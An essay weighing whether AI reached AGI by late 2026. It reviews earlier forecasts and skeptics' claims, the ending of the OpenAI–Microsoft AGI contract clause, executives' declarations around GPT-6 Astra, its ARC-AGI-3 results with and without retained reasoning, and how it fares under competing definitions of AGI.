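Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk made their November predictions on the same day, at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. Huang was talking about a machine that takes tests, and AI reached that standard well before his deadline. Musk's prediction is harder to judge because of its wording. Nine days before his three years ran out, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a feat at least as hard as many discoveries of new physics. He was arguably right if any achievement of that kind was enough, but wrong if he meant that one system would match both the best novelists and the best scientists.

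Musk also moved his predicted date earlier, from about 2029 in July 2023 to about 2025 in April 2024, whereas forecasters who miss tend to push their dates back.

Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was then running Inflection AI, made the clearest mistake. Models invent facts less often than they did in 2023, but in September 2025 OpenAI researchers were still publishing explanations of why it happens. The prediction about GPT-5 was wrong on both counts. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, twenty months late. In The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025), Altman called it "generally intelligent" but said it did not keep learning from new things it found while in use, as an AGI should.

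The two predictions that came true set modest standards, one requiring AI to hold a good conversation and the other to pass a set of tests. The ones that failed required AI to surpass the best person or to stop making mistakes. Some people correctly expected AI to learn human skills quickly, but those who expected it to become reliable just as quickly were wrong.

### What skeptics said language models would not do

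Skeptics seldom gave dates. They usually said that language models could not do something, which implied that they never would. Unlike a claim that something could happen, such a claim can be refuted by a single counterexample but not confirmed by waiting.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Chomsky and two colleagues, March 2023 | Programs like ChatGPT may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | None | Wrong about the example |
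| Sara Hooker, April 2023 | It is very unlikely that one event will let researchers check a box and declare AGI | None | Right so far |
| Caswell Barry, July 2023 | A shortage of new text might stop models improving | None | Too hedged to score, but models kept improving |
| Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, February 2024 | Language models cannot plan by themselves | None | Refuted, at least for models that reason before answering |
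| Gary Marcus, around the end of 2024 | AI will not be able to do eight of ten chosen tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, nobody sensible will build an AI system around a language model | January 2030 | Open, but looks unlikely |

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had good evidence when he made his claim. His group tested models on rearranging stacks of blocks, in a setting much like SHRDLU's, and the best ordinary language model solved only about 63% of the problems. In September 2024 the group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8%, though it did far worse on problems with 20 or more blocks. Kambhampati treats such models as a different kind of system, which is defensible. But o1 is still a language model with extra training, so the claim was wrong if taken as a limit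 on the whole approach.

Chomsky and his colleagues wrote in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to people, when it means that people cannot talk to John. Language models interpret the sentence correctly.

Hooker's claim was about how people would react, and it has held up better than the claims about what models could do.

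### What a declaration of AGI was worth

For several years OpenAI had a financial reason to announce AGI and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, which was far too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars.

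The $100 billion test was meant to be more exact. According to documents described by the news site The Information in December 2024, an agreement from the previous year said OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. This test has little to do with intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a true AGI that its owner gave away would never qualify. It also required only the "ability" to generate the money, so the two companies could still have argued over whether OpenAI had passed.

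OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure in October 2025 so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's secret research methods would last until the panel's verdict or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also said it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

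On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and the terms of their agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause had ended. Quartz (2026) reached the same conclusion and cited a report that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue.

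At that rate, a verified declaration of AGI under the October terms would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion it earned, while one under the April terms would have saved nothing. OpenAI therefore had less to gain from announcing AGI after April, but it also no longer had to convince a panel of experts.

### The companies drop the word and take it up again

In January 2025 Altman wrote in his blog post "Reflections" that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He also described superintelligence as the real prize, according to the Marketing AI Institute. The same weekend he told Bloomberg that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. He preferred OpenAI's five-level scale. Its levels are chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and AI that can do the work of a whole organization, and he said that each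 would count as AGI to some people. On 20 January he denied rumors that OpenAI had already built AGI.

Other leaders were also backing away from the word. Amodei had written in October 2024 that he disliked it and preferred "powerful AI". In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called companies' claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. In August, Fortune (2025) reported a "wholesale vibe shift". Altman had just called AGI "not a super-useful term". Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called it overhyped, and Schmidt, who in April had predicted AGI within three to five years, urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

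Disappointment with GPT-5, which came out that month, probably doesn't explain this, because Altman had already called AGI a sloppy term in January, when he was most confident. He seems to have thought all along that it was badly defined, and to have used it when it suited him. He later said on the Big Technology Podcast that the industry's mistake was never defining AGI, and Windows Central reported his suggestion that AGI might already have arrived unnoticed.

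Talk of AGI returned in 2026. In March Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI. Fortune (2026) points out that the question was odd, because Fridman had defined AGI as AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. In April Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that they were "going to go to AGI". In July Altman went further, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

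In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus replied that none of these executives had defined the singularity. He argued that AI had met none of the usual definitions, including Good's machine that far surpasses any person, Kurzweil's merger of people with computers, and a point beyond which nobody can foresee the future. He wrote that people could still switch the systems off and that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again.

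### September 2026

A few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing ...". The remark comes secondhand from Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, but it fits what he had been saying for almost two years.

Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), he says he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), which covers the same briefing, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces. He considered it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI.

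When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman, the company's president, answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman had said that AGI had arrived, but the launch documents did not mention it, as Business Standard and NDTV noted.

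On Sunday 6 September, Huang posted that AGI had arrived. He first wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 300,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, then deleted that post and gave the figure as 100,000. In a response quoted by Business Today, Marcus said that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang, who sells the chips, had a financial interest in the answer.

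Huang did have one, though that doesn't make him wrong. The bigger problem is that his definition kept changing. In 2023 he meant a machine that passes ordinary tests, in March 2026 he meant one that builds a billion-dollar company, and in September he gave no definition. AGI had arrived before Astra by the first definition, but nobody had shown it by the second, because no AI had built such a company. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that the idea remained "a hypothetical" until one did.

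Roytburg also looked at how investors reacted. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria thought investors were rewarding companies tied to OpenAI because Astra had put it back in the lead, which is no evidence either way about AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argued that share prices are a poor guide anyway and that people should look at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. By his rule of thumb, each percentage point of extra economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be somewhere near 10%, but they are far below that. Two economists at MIT found that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model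 releases.

This is good evidence that investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because a machine could match people at most cognitive tasks for years before companies reorganized their work around it. Halperin also thinks Astra falls short of AGI, but the experiment he described used its predecessor, GPT-5.6, which he had to supervise for three hours while it moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

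### What the 99.9% score measured

The most quoted evidence for Astra was its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Each problem is a small turn-based game that the player has never seen and gets no instructions for. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The score also depends on efficiency, which ARC Prize measures by comparing the AI's number of moves on each level with the median for the people who completed it.

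ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results, one for each way ARC Prize ran the test. In the standard version, the model chooses what to write in its notes after each move, and only the notes carry over to the next. In the other version, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses it when it grows too long. Astra kept its notes in the standard test, so some press accounts overstated the handicap when they said its memory was wiped after every move.

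| Reasoning effort | Standard test | Hidden reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was kept, Astra scored almost perfectly at every effort setting. When its reasoning was not kept, its score at the highest setting was more than three times its score at the low one. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference between the two results comes mainly from memory.

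The 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard test is fairer for comparing companies, because every model plays through the same simple software. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in saying that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the higher score, since Brockman also based his argument on what Astra could do with a computer.

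Either score was a big step up from a few months earlier, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. At its maximum setting, and with its reasoning kept, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, and it openly acknowledged that it was wrong.

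ARC Prize nevertheless did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, so they test only a small part of that ability. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove AGI. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72%, so anyone who calls Astra AGI because of this test should call them AGI too.

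### Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus found that Astra could do one or two of the ten tasks on a list he had drawn up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024. Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, for charity, that AI would manage at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

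The ten tasks require an AI to follow an unfamiliar film, laughing at the right moments, and to answer questions about a new novel. It must write biographies and legal briefs without making anything up, and learn almost any new video game within hours. It must also write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description and convert ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three tasks are to write Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays and to make Nobel-level discoveries, all with little or no human help.

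Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these describe superintelligence. That is true of the last three, which almost nobody can do. A machine that matched a well-educated adult at everything would manage at most seven, so Brundage would lose. Marcus introduced the list in July as things an AGI "as good or better than the best human" should be able to do, but *A Definition of AGI*, which he helped to write, requires only that an AGI match a well-educated adult.

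Even allowing for Forrester's objection, Astra falls short if Marcus's count is right, because it also failed at least five of the seven easier tasks. Marcus may have credited it with too few tasks, since ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to the video game task, though only with simple games. The Riemann proof in November is also relevant to the tasks about Nobel-level discoveries and computer-checkable proofs, although Alpöge guided the early work. Anyone who repeated the count in December would probably get a higher number, but would be unlikely to reach eight.

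### What three veterans of the field think

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser asks three people who were thinking about AGI long before the term was widely known whether it has arrived. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, says that AGI came with the first large language models, as he and Norvig argued in 2023. He now argues that a model must learn a great deal about the world to do the seemingly narrow task of predicting the next word well. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. He thinks that people who still deny that AGI exists are usually asking for superintelligence or consciousness.

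Musser objects that people can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or write music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such division between language and reasoning. That is a fair reply, since his claim is about how these models work.

Ben Goertzel, who gave the field its name, has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Most definitions of AGI require a machine that can do what a capable person does, so his first point comes close to conceding that Astra is AGI. The lack of a creative spark was a reasonable impression of a model in September, but it is harder to maintain about AI in general after the Riemann proof.

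Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, says that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason much better after reading far less. He objects that today's models read the whole internet and use enormous computing power even for simple questions. ARC Prize's figures give an idea of the gap in energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of ARC Prize's games, while Astra's runs on the whole set cost $17,000 or more at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Bach is right that the models are inefficient, but his standard is stricter than the definitions in use, because he asks a machine to learn better than people do.

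### Astra by each definition

The table applies the definitions in use to Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noema essay: competent at almost any measurable information task | AGI | Weaker models arguably qualified in 2023 |
| Huang in 2023: tests of basic intelligence at an ordinary person's level | AGI | It does better than most people on such tests |
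| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI": the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Probably AGI | It is strong across mathematics, code, science and writing, but nobody has run a full set of tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI*: the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Probably not | It has no lasting memory of what it learns in use |
| Legg's "minimal AGI": the cognitive things people can typically do | Not settled | Nobody has carried out the long search for failures that he proposed |
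| ARC Prize: acquires any skill as efficiently as a person | Not shown | The games cover a narrow range of skills |
| Huang in March 2026: builds a $1 billion company | Not shown | No AI had done it |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not AGI | It often fails at long office tasks and does no physical work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): every task, better and cheaper than human workers | Not HLMI | People are still better at many physical tasks |

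The verdict on the charter is the most open to argument, because Brockman was speaking for the company that wrote it. Business Standard compares Astra's launch scores with the charter's definition. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. These percentages don't measure shares of the economy, and people wouldn't score 100% on such tests either. But a system that fails at more than half of the workflows it tries doesn't yet outperform people at most paid work, even if the definition covers only work done at a computer.

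Memory matters for more than one of these verdicts. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and gave both zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2025, Altman cited the same gap to explain why GPT-5 fell short, and OpenAI closed only part of it with Astra. Astra can carry its reasoning through a long game, but it does not get better at an employer's work over a month on the job, as a new employee would.
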